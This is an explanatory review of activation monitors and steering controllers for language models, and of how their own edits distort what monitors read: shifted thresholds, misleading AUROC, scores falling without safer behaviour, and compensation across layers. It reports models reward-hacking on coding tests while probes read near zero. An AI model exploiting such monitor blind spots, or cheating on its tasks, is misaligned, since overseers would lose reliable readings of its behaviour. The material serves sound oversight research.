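# Activation monitors and the distribution shift caused by their own interventions

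## How a monitor comes to change what it reads

An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers, rather than its text, to estimate whether some property is present, such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer. Many monitors only raise an alarm. Others are used to intervene on the model, either by software that edits the internal numbers whenever the monitor's score gets too high or by developers who use the score to train the model. Developers usually fit the monitor beforehand, on the unmodified model. After an intervention, the numbers the monitor reads are partly a result of that intervention, and they may look unlike anything in the data the monitor was fitted on. Whether the monitor stays accurate depends on how the intervention affects the numbers it reads.

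### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. A forward pass is one run through the network, and a rollout is one complete generation together with the internal numbers the model computed while producing it.

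Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share the same basic design. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. At every token position, the model carries a long vector of numbers up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The model's activations are the numbers in these vectors and the other numbers the network computes along the way.

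Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A part of each layer called attention also copies information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the current one. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention draws only on the current position and those before it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

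### Probes and edits

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector at some chosen layer, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, with the score measuring how far h lies along it. A threshold turns the score into a decision.

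Computing w requires labelled examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built theirs in pairs. For a deception probe, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the same unfinished factual sentence about Pluto twice, once after an instruction calling the assistant honest and once after an instruction calling it deceptive. They repeated this with about 300 other facts, recorded the activations on the unfinished sentences, and computed w in two ways. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average "honest" activation from the average "deceptive" one. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

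Production monitors work on the same principle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind fitted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is running the probe, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking another language model. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and picked the τ that minimised the weighted total on their validation data, so the threshold depends on that data as well as on the probe.

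A direction of the same kind can also be used to change what a model does. This is usually called steering, and the change made to the activations is called an edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes the average activation over responses that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over those that do not, and scales the result to length one to get a vector v. During generation, software adds αv to the residual stream at one layer and at every token position. The number α sets the strength and sign of the edit, and α = 0 serves as a control. The study made the edit at layer 40, halfway through the network, so half the layers remained to act on the altered activations.

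The effect of steering on behaviour varies a good deal. Bajwa and Poesio steered their model towards treating situations as high-stakes, and a second model rated how strongly the replies did so on a scale from 1 to 10. On prompts like those used to build the steering vector, the average rating rose from 4.1 without steering to 7.5 at the strongest setting. On real conversations from another dataset, it rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, and strong steering made the text less coherent.

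The monitor and the edit can use different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Adding αv to h changes a probe's score at that layer by exactly α(w·v), so for an edit of a given size, the change is largest when v and w point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

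### One request through a controller

A controller is a monitor together with a rule that turns its score into an edit. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the tests are wrong, so that only cheating will pass them. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, ran a controller in this situation on the model Qwen3.5-27B. While the model reasons about the task, the following happens at each token:

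1. The first layers run as usual, up to layer 35.
2. The controller computes p = v·h, the position of the activation along a direction associated with cheating.
3. It compares p with a threshold τ. If p is at or below τ, nothing changes.
4. If p is above τ, the controller subtracts the excess, replacing h with h − (p − τ)v. With τ = −8, one of the settings they tried, a token at −3 moves back by 5 units and ends up at exactly −8.
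5. The remaining layers run on the altered vector, the model picks its next token, and the cycle begins again.

At that setting, the rate of cheating fell from 27% to 3%. The operation, called activation capping, comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which used it to keep chat models from drifting out of their normal assistant role. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses a simpler rule, subtracting a fixed vector either at every step or only when a gating score exceeds a threshold.

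A monitor that only raises an alarm does not change the model's activations on a given input. An alarm may end a conversation or bring in a human reviewer, and so change which conversations remain to be read, but every activation the monitor reads still comes from the unaltered model. With a controller, some of the activations come from a model that the controller has altered.

### Three routes from the edit back to the reading

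An edit stays in the residual stream for the rest of the forward pass, so any probe that reads the same token at a higher layer reads an edited vector. This can easily happen. For two of the three behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio studied, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 and reading worked best at layer 19 or 20, so a controller that used the best layers for both would read downstream of its own edit. Lu and colleagues had to cap 8 to 16 neighbouring layers at once to get useful effects, and every capped layer except the lowest receives a stream that the cap may already have altered.

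A probe is even less informative when it reads at the point of the edit. After a cap, the new position along v is min(p, τ), so a probe that reads along v at that point can never read a value above τ, whatever the model is doing. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting probes, solves for the smallest edit that brings the probe's own probability to 0.9999, then measures success by applying the same probe to the edited state, so a high score mostly reflects the choice of edit. Edited vectors can also be unusual in ways unrelated to the target direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one group of editing methods left between 44.7% and 100% of activations outside the normal range of vector lengths.

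When a monitor edits the activations at one token, it can change the next token the model picks. That token becomes input for everything after it, so the rollout differs from what it would have been without the edit. The edit can also affect later positions more directly, because they attend to the edited vectors of earlier tokens. This happens only in layers above the edit, since attention at a given layer uses the other tokens' vectors at the same depth. In an ordinary transformer, a probe that reads at or below the edited layer, before the edit takes place, therefore never receives an edited vector. The controller of Meek and colleagues reads this way, but the edit can still affect its readings through the text.

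*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives limited evidence that edits travel in this way. Adding a direction at zero strength reproduced the original output exactly, while a nonzero edit reached later states and lasted about 32 tokens. Looped models pass their vectors through the same layers several times, so the 32-token figure may not apply to ordinary models.

In a conversation, an intervention also affects later activations by changing what the user says. When Lu and colleagues tested their cap on long conversations, they replayed the original user messages word for word with the cap on. This keeps the comparison controlled but leaves out the user's effect, since a live user would have responded to the new replies.

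A monitor can change a model's activations through training, without anyone editing them while the model runs. The monitor's score enters the training objective, and training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine how every layer computes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the current model writes completions, probes score its activations, and each update changes the weights to lower the score. The change is permanent and affects how the model processes every later input. If a probe is frozen (not updated during training), its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

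### Shift from outside, and two kinds of data

Classifiers often lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Most of this distribution shift is unrelated to a monitor's actions. Users send new kinds of request. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 13.7% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones, which were absent from its training data. Developers also update models for unrelated reasons. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" under which a probe fitted on the base model should keep working after such updates. Duan found that probes mostly kept working when developers stored the weights at lower precision but often failed when they trained the model further.

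Distribution shift from outside sources would happen even if the monitor did nothing, and developers can often prepare for it by gathering long prompts or running the updated model. But the shift a controller causes depends on the controller itself. Lowering its threshold makes it edit more tokens and produces a different set of activations, and refitting its probe changes them again. Recordings of the model running without edits do not contain these activations.

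On-policy data come from the system as it will run in deployment, here with the controller switched on. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, most often the uncontrolled model. Usage varies between papers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* uses "on-policy" to mean that the current model wrote the completions, with no controller involved.

### Ranking and thresholds

Most studies report a probe's quality as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

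Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2. Of the nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful request scores higher in all but one (4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Now suppose the threshold is 6.5 and an edit moves every score by the same amount.

| | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Caught at 6.5 | False alarms at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
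| No edit | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 2 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score 3 lower | 6, 4, 1 | 3, 0, −1 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score 3 higher | 12, 10, 7 | 9, 6, 5 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The ranking never changes, so the AUROC doesn't either, but the monitor has stopped working in the second row. Adding a constant αv to the activations has this effect on a linear probe at the same layer, because it shifts every score by α(w·v). A controller that edits only the high-scoring cases can also change the ranking.

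Thresholds can fail even without any edits. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to do harm. Gao treats this result as inconclusive because the test fell short of the 40 such cases required beforehand. Two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new data. Meek and colleagues had a related problem when they moved their steering vectors from coding to ordinary questions. The activations had a different distribution, and the team set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings.

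Controllers are especially vulnerable to this because they check the threshold repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings, and 64% over twenty. Readings at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure for a controller will be lower, but each false alarm also triggers an edit that can alter later readings. Resetting the threshold with Gao's method takes at least 59 new, independent harmless cases to certify a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. Those cases must come from the distribution the monitor reads in use, which means on-policy data for a monitor that acts.

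## Controllers fitted on the uncontrolled model

Since 2024, researchers have published several controllers that choose their edits with a small network fitted on recordings of the unedited model. BRT-Align is a useful example because its equations show where the recordings stop matching the edits. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, tested it on five open models, from Qwen2-1.5B to gpt-oss-20b. BRT-Align decides how to intervene using a value function, which is a learned estimate, made from the current state, of how the rest of a rollout will turn out. This value function estimates the outcome if nobody intervenes.

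### From recorded completions to a value at every token

Karnik and Bansal took their prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harmful content, with about 301,000 prompts for training. Each model generated its own completions, with no edits. At every token, the researchers recorded h_t, that token's activation vector at layer 20.

The labels came from a RoBERTa model, a small text classifier that detects offensive language and whose training data included about 58 million tweets. Given the text up to token t, the classifier outputs a probability c that it is offensive, and the label is

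ℓ(h_t) = 0.5 − c

A label of zero or below counts as a failure. The label depends only on the text, and the activation is what the model computed while producing that text.

A label describes the text so far, while a value function has to look ahead. Karnik and Bansal borrow their method from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states lead a system into failure. They work backwards from the last token T, where V(h_T) = ℓ(h_T). At every earlier token,

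V(h_t) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(h_t) + γ·min(ℓ(h_t), V(h_{t+1}))

with γ = 0.99. Suppose a four-token completion has labels 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The value is 0.1 at the last token and −0.2 at the third. At the second it is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.195, and at the first it is −0.189. The failure at the third token shows up in the values from the start, although the first two labels look fine. A simpler variant gives every token the final label, 0.1 in this case. In both variants, a network with two hidden layers learns to predict the value from the single vector h_t.

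During generation, the controller computes V(h_t) at each token. If the value is above a threshold τ, the controller leaves h_t unchanged. Otherwise it draws candidate edits u from a ball of radius R, computes V(h_t + u) for each, and adds the edit with the highest value to h_t.

The cheating controller of Meek and colleagues reads each activation only before editing it. BRT-Align applies its network both to the unedited activation and to every candidate edited vector, even though the network operates at the layer where the edit happens.

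### The value of leaving the model alone

Karnik and Bansal write down two value functions. The uncontrolled one is the lowest label the rollout will reach if the model continues with no edits:

V(h_t) = min over k ≥ t of ℓ(h_k)

The controlled one is the best such minimum that any policy π for choosing edits could secure, where u_k = π(h_k) is the edit at token k:

V*(h_t) = max over π of [ min over k ≥ t of ℓ(h_k + u_k) ]

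They then compute only V and use it for both detection and steering. Making no edits is one possible policy, so V* is never lower than V. A state with V ≤ 0 will fail if left alone, but an edit may still rescue it.

V is the right quantity for an alarm, which has to predict whether the model will go wrong by itself. Using V to choose edits would also be harmless if V were correct for every vector, edited or not, and leaving the activation alone were always an option. The chosen edit would then give a state worth at least V(h_t). Because V is a minimum over everything that follows, its value could not fall at the next token, and the next edit could only raise it or leave it unchanged. The finished text would therefore be at least as safe as the unedited text.

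Even an exact V could lead the controller to pass over the best edit. Suppose edit A leads to text that stays acceptable, with a value of 0.1. Edit B leads to text that would turn offensive 20 tokens later without another edit, so its value is −0.2, but a small second edit would prevent that and raise the value to 0.4. Because V describes the uncontrolled model, it ignores later edits, and the controller chooses A. The user gets a safe reply, but a somewhat worse one than if the controller had used a value function that included later edits and chosen B.

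The bigger problem is that V isn't exact. The network was fitted on vectors that the model produced from real text. h_t + u is not such a vector, so it has no label in the dataset, and the only way to get one is to let the model continue from it and score the result. The network also takes only h_t as input, while the model's later layers attend to earlier tokens too. After an edit, the activations at those tokens are still the ones that accompanied the original h_t.

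Choosing the highest-valued candidate makes these errors worse because it favours edits whose value the network overestimates. If the network badly overestimates one candidate in a hundred, a search over 300 independent candidates has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An alarm applied to ordinary text does not have this bias, because the text was not selected for its score.

### What the tests of BRT-Align cover

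On Llama2-7b, the recursive version caught 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones, while the simpler version caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Averaged over the test datasets, the recursive version first flagged an offensive completion between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the model, and the simpler one between the 10th and 29th. All these completions came from the unedited model, so the test conditions matched those used to fit the network. The results support using V as an alarm, but they don't show how well it works on edited vectors.

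For steering, Karnik and Bansal mainly report how many of the prompts whose unedited response was offensive got an inoffensive response after steering. The table gives this figure for the recursive version, along with the safety rate over all prompts and the sizes of the vectors.

| Model | Offensive responses made inoffensive | Safe responses, all prompts: no edits → edits | Longest layer-20 vector | Edit radius R |
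|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% → 96.8% | 80 | 100 |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% → 95.9% | 3,024 | 120 |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% → 96.6% | 218 | 80 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% → 97.0% | 117.5 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% → 98.3% | 14,144 | 4,000 |

The RoBERTa classifier that supplied the training labels also scored the responses for offensiveness, so an edit that exploits the classifier's errors counts as a success. In one of the paper's examples, Llama2-7b's original response described sexual violence. The steered response was a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but hardly a sensible continuation. On every model, the recursive version also had the lowest coherence of the four methods compared, where coherence is the similarity between prompt and response.

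Testing only on offensive responses also favours any method that changes the text, since most of a model's responses are inoffensive. On gpt-oss-20b, two earlier controllers, SaP and RE-Control, each made about 40% of the offensive responses inoffensive. But over all prompts, the safety rate with either controller was 98.0%, slightly below the 98.1% without edits, so they presumably made about as many inoffensive responses offensive. The rates over all prompts are less certain because they come from a single training run. BRT-Align outperformed both controllers on each measure, but the study has no comparison with random edits of the same size, which would show how much of its gain comes from the value function.

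The size of the edits is also a concern. On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, R is larger than the longest activation vector measured at that layer. Qwen2-1.5B's vectors have 1,536 entries, and in that many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If the candidates are spread uniformly through the ball, almost all of them have a length near 100. A random edit is also nearly at right angles to the original vector, so the edited vector will usually be at least about 100 long, whereas no unedited vector was longer than 80. Karnik and Bansal chose R and τ based on results on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets in the evaluation, so edits this large evidently did well on the measures used.

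The appendices cover the training settings, the choice of layer, further detection and steering results, and the search for R and τ, but they do not report the value function's accuracy on edited vectors. A simple test would apply an edit, let the model finish without further edits, and compare the lowest label it reaches with the predicted V(h_t + u).

### Small steps and one round of policy iteration

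RE-Control, the older of the two controllers that Karnik and Bansal used for comparison, makes the same substitution. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), who explain this choice in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, sampled responses from the unedited model and scored each finished response with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. They then fitted V so that each state's value matched the next state's value, and the final state's value matched the reward. V therefore estimates the reward the model will get if it continues without edits.

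To edit, RE-Control starts from u = 0 and repeatedly moves u a small step in the direction that raises V(h_t + u) fastest. It does this at every token, with no threshold.

Control theorists would normally use V in policy iteration, where they estimate the current policy's value, use that estimate to improve the policy, and repeat until nothing changes. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to stay close to the original model. Their starting policy makes no edits, so they need only the original model's value function. This is reasonable as long as the edits are small, because the network's predictions are likely to be roughly right for vectors close to the recorded ones.

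At moderate settings, RE-Control raised the share of Vicuna-7B's responses that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's preferred response from 57.6% to 75.6%. For Falcon-7B, the share rose from 42.3% to 58.0%. These judgments are better evidence than a score from the labelling classifier, because GPT-4 had no part in producing the training rewards.

The reward fell with larger steps, and coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero at extreme settings. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in *Pref-CTRL*. They added human preference pairs when training the value function, still using activations from a frozen model, and the reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps before declining. A value function that is wrong far from its training data would produce this decline, but an accurate one could too, because a large step can overshoot a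 peak. Neither result is enough to identify the cause.

Later users have not always kept the edits small. When Karnik and Bansal tuned RE-Control for Llama2-7b, they selected 200 steps with a step size of 10, the largest values they tried for both.

### Safe regions in place of values

SaP, short for Safety Polytope, has no value function. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, fitted a boundary around the activations of safe text. A small encoder g turns each activation into features z = g(h). As *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) sets out, an activation counts as safe only if it satisfies all K inequalities

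φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k

where the vectors φ_k and the limits ξ_k are learned. During generation, SaP leaves an activation alone if it satisfies them all. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change that makes it do so, usually settling for an approximate answer.

Chen and colleagues in theory treat each label as showing whether expected future harm under some policy stays within a limit. But the labels they use describe existing text, so the boundary reflects how that text was produced and gives no information about how the model behaves after an edit.

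SaP cut the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, barely changed, but Chen and colleagues report that the models, Ministral-8B in particular, could produce incoherent text when attacked.

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network classifier of the same size as SaP and used it to steer the models in the same way. It classified 97.3% of test activations correctly on Llama2-7B, against 91.2% for SaP, and was also more accurate on the other two models. But it defended the models less well. They attribute SaP's better defense to its geometric structure. Another possible reason is that accuracy on unedited activations is a poor guide to accuracy on edited ones. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

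A value function can also be useful for steering when it is a poor detector. In Karnik and Bansal's tests on Llama2-7b, RE-Control's value function flagged almost none of the offensive completions, yet editing with it raised the overall safety rate from 90.1% to 93.7%. The values were too high to fall below the flagging threshold, but the direction in which they increased was still useful for steering.

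### A guarantee about the learned barrier

BarrierSteer comes with a mathematical guarantee. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, learn one or more functions b(h), each meant to be zero or above when an activation is safe and negative when it is not. With a single function, the controller steps in when b(h_t) is negative. It starts from the model's own movement since the previous token, h_t − h_{t−1}, and finds the closest movement u that satisfies

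∇b(h_t)·u + r·b(h_t) ≥ 0

It then replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. The gradient ∇b points in the direction of b's fastest increase, so the first term approximates how much the movement changes b. The constant r sets the strength of the correction. The condition forces b to rise when it is negative and would allow it to fall when it is positive, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Control engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

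Tran and colleagues prove that if an activation starts inside the learned safe region, the update keeps it there. If it starts outside, each update multiplies the violation by at most e^(−r), which at their default of r = 0.01 shrinks it by at least about 1%. The proof assumes that the activation moves exactly as the controller directs, which is only a local approximation. The model computes a new activation from the text at the next token, so the guarantee does not carry over from one token to the next, and the proof does not establish whether the corrections stay stable over a whole generation.

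The proof is about b, a network fitted to data. Tran and colleagues ran each model on labelled responses and collected about 2.75 million activations per model, giving every token in a response the same label. They did this before the controller existed, so none of the activations had been edited. If b is positive at an edited vector but the model goes on to write harmful text from there, the proof still holds. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers being accurate. b must be accurate on edited activations as well as ordinary ones, because the vectors that matter most are the ones the controller moves to by following b's gradient.

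Despite this caveat, BarrierSteer reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods to between 0% and 1.3% on four models, tested with harmful requests it had not been trained on. The HarmBench classifier both supplied the labels and scored the results. An adaptive attack that was absent from the training data succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 25% on Qwen2-1.5B, 20% on Ministral-8B and 2% on Llama2-7B. Against the undefended models, it succeeded 62% to 74% of the time.

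Tran and colleagues also tried using the barrier only to decide when to edit, with a fixed direction for the edit. This worked much less well, so the barrier's gradient carries useful information near the data. Strengthening the correction by raising r from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8% and raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 77%.

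### The opposite mismatch in a robot arm

The studies of language models leave open how much the choice of training data matters. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly, with the mismatch reversed, on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. An ordinary policy proposed each action, and a safety filter changed the action if a learned value function rated it too risky.

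Developers usually train such a value function on rollouts of a separate safety policy, whose only objective is to avoid failure and which may never grasp the bag. In use, the filter has to rate the ordinary policy's actions, such as dragging the bag along the table. These actions hardly appear in the training data, so the value function is least accurate for the actions it most needs to rate. BRT-Align's network has the reverse problem, because it was fitted on ordinary behaviour but has to rate interventions.

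Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter on data split evenly between rollouts from a task-oriented policy and rollouts from the safety policy. They compared it with an otherwise similar filter trained without the task-oriented rollouts. On an unsafe lifting motion, the second filter moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials, and it violated safety more often than the first. The experiment varied the source of the data and observed the effect, though the trials were few and a robot's actions differ from edits to a vector. For a language model, the equivalent remedy is to refit the value function on rollouts generated with the controller switched on.

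Better value estimates don't solve every problem that interventions cause. In one set of 20 trials, the mixed filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 60% of the trials. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations that the ordinary policy had not been trained to handle. A frozen language model can have the same difficulty with an edited activation, even if the value function rates that activation correctly.

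## What an edit does to a score read in the same pass

When a controller adds the same αv to every activation, every score from a linear probe at that layer shifts by α(w·v). The ranking doesn't change, and shifting the threshold by the same amount restores the monitor's original decisions.

Scores are sure to keep their ranking only if every input gets the same edit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* scales its edits to the length of the activation, replacing h with h + a‖h‖v for a fixed strength a. This changes the score by a‖h‖(w·v). The scores of longer activations therefore change more, so two inputs can swap places in the ranking even though the controller edits both at the same strength.

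### Editing only the flagged inputs

Many controllers edit only the inputs their monitor flags, which changes the ranking much more. Suppose harmless requests score −1 on average, harmful ones score +1, and the threshold is 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the monitor flags every harmful request and no harmless one. The controller then edits the flagged requests, and a probe reads the result. The AUROC values in the table are for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group.

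| Shift on flagged requests | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0.998 |
| −1.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| −2.4 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.29 |

A shift of −1.6 makes the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap so heavily that a threshold can no longer separate them. A shift of −2.4 reverses their order, so the probe rates the harmful requests as safer.

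Edits of this size are normal. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their steering directions so that a coefficient of +1 moves activations from the average without a behaviour to the average with it, and they tested coefficients from −2 to +2. In the example, a coefficient of −1 would shift the harmful scores by −2, so the shifts in the table correspond to coefficients of −0.8 and −1.2, well inside the tested range.

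The controller can avoid this problem because it has a record of which requests it edited and by how much. It can save the score from just before the edit, or subtract α(w·v) from the score read afterward. A separate monitor without access to that record can't do this. Readings from later layers are also harder to correct, because the layers in between have already processed the edited activations.

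### Lower scores without safer behaviour

In the example, the fall from +1 to −0.6 in the score at the edited layer is determined by w·v. It would be the same if the later layers ignored v and the model wrote the harmful reply anyway. Because the model's behaviour depends on what the rest of the network does with v, a low score after the edit is no evidence that the model has become safer.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) identified directions linked to a model giving in and switching its answer, then removed one such direction from the activations of each of three models. A probe along the removed direction can no longer tell one input from another, but switching fell in only one of the models. It fell by 4.8 percentage points where the direction had predicted switching with a score of 0.778, and did not change where the scores were 0.632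 and 0.710. Three models are too few to establish a cut-off, but the 0.632 score was statistically significant and that model still did not depend on the direction.

A monitor can also give low readings for reasons unrelated to any edit. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), a probe read about one in a billion from the first recorded training step, while the models learned to cheat on their tasks. To know whether an intervention worked, developers need to check the model's output, as Meek and colleagues did when they counted how often their capped model still cheated.

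### Readings at later layers

An edit changes the activation at a later layer in two ways. The vector αv is still in the residual stream, and the layers in between now add something different from what they would have added. If Δ is that difference and w′ contains the weights of a probe at the later layer, the probe's score changes by

α(w′·v) + w′·Δ

The first term is the same for every input that receives the edit. The second varies because the layers are nonlinear, and their response to the edit depends on the input, so even a uniform edit can change how inputs rank at a later layer. If Δ points against the edit, the two terms partly cancel and the reading moves back towards its unedited value. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair.

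Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, observed this kind of fading in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model rate how happy, sad or angry a story was after each sentence. They fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations and used the probe weights as steering vectors. Steering towards happiness at a single layer raised the reading at that layer, but the change disappeared from the probe readings within a few layers and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they edited layers 7 to 14 together, the change lasted to the output.

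Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but the separate probes they fitted at each layer could also explain it. An edit along one layer's probe weights may barely change the next layer's probe score, even if the edit remains in the stream. They also found that a difference-of-means edit at a single layer did change the ratings, so fading depends on the direction of the edit.

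*Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports similar fading in a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked reply and fills in the words over many steps. Probes estimated how much of the reply was already filled in. After an edit at layer 6 meant to change this estimate, the readings returned almost to normal by the last layers, unless the edit aimed for an extreme value such as a finished reply. Edits at layer 29 changed the model's confidence in the expected direction, while edits in early layers had effects much like those of random edits. The model can compute the true value from the masks in its input, and the paper concludes that it does so several times across its layers. A model could perhaps recover the harmfulness of a request from the text in the same way, but the study did not test this.

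Other edits last much longer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect on behaviour unless it came late in the network, from about block 22 in a Qwen model and block 18 in a Llama model. The behaviour therefore still depended on the original vector many layers after the edit. This suggests that a monitor could remove much of the distortion by subtracting αv from the activation before scoring it, although the experiment measured behaviour rather than probe scores.

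Researchers also disagree about whether compensation is a response to the intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses earlier studies where later parts of a model made up for a deleted component, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. It argues that those parts already counteract the component in the unedited model, so deleting it only changes how much they have to counteract. If the same is true of steering, compensation should grow predictably with the size of the edit, and developers could measure it before deployment. However, the evidence comes from deletions, and added vectors may behave differently.

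Compensation can also be partial and spread over many tokens. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steered models sometimes corrected themselves partway through a reply but did not fully remove the effect of the steering.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The formulas above describe linear probes. Value functions like those of BRT-Align and RE-Control are less predictable on vectors unlike their training data, and so is the rest of the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested whether common interventions produce such vectors. For all three methods they tested, including one that adds a difference-of-means vector to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations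 were from each other.

For example, suppose that natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin, even though each coordinate is within its natural range.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a random vector produces, with probability one, an activation that no prompt would produce exactly. But this is true even of a tiny edit, so the theorem doesn't show that steered activations are far from natural ones.

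An edit's size matters relative to how much activations normally vary in its direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) calculates how easily a linear test could detect an edit αv, assuming that natural activations follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. How easily the test detects it depends on α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). If v has length one and variation along v is independent of variation in other directions, this equals α divided by the standard deviation along v. An edit of 6 units is then easy to detect if the standard deviation is 2 units, but not if it is 20. The edit's path can matter too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that edits following the curved region of natural activations gave more natural outputs than edits in a straight line.

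Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless when the later computation ignores it. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and the edit adds δ with Wδ = 0, the product is unchanged. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, or when it changes behaviour only in untested contexts.

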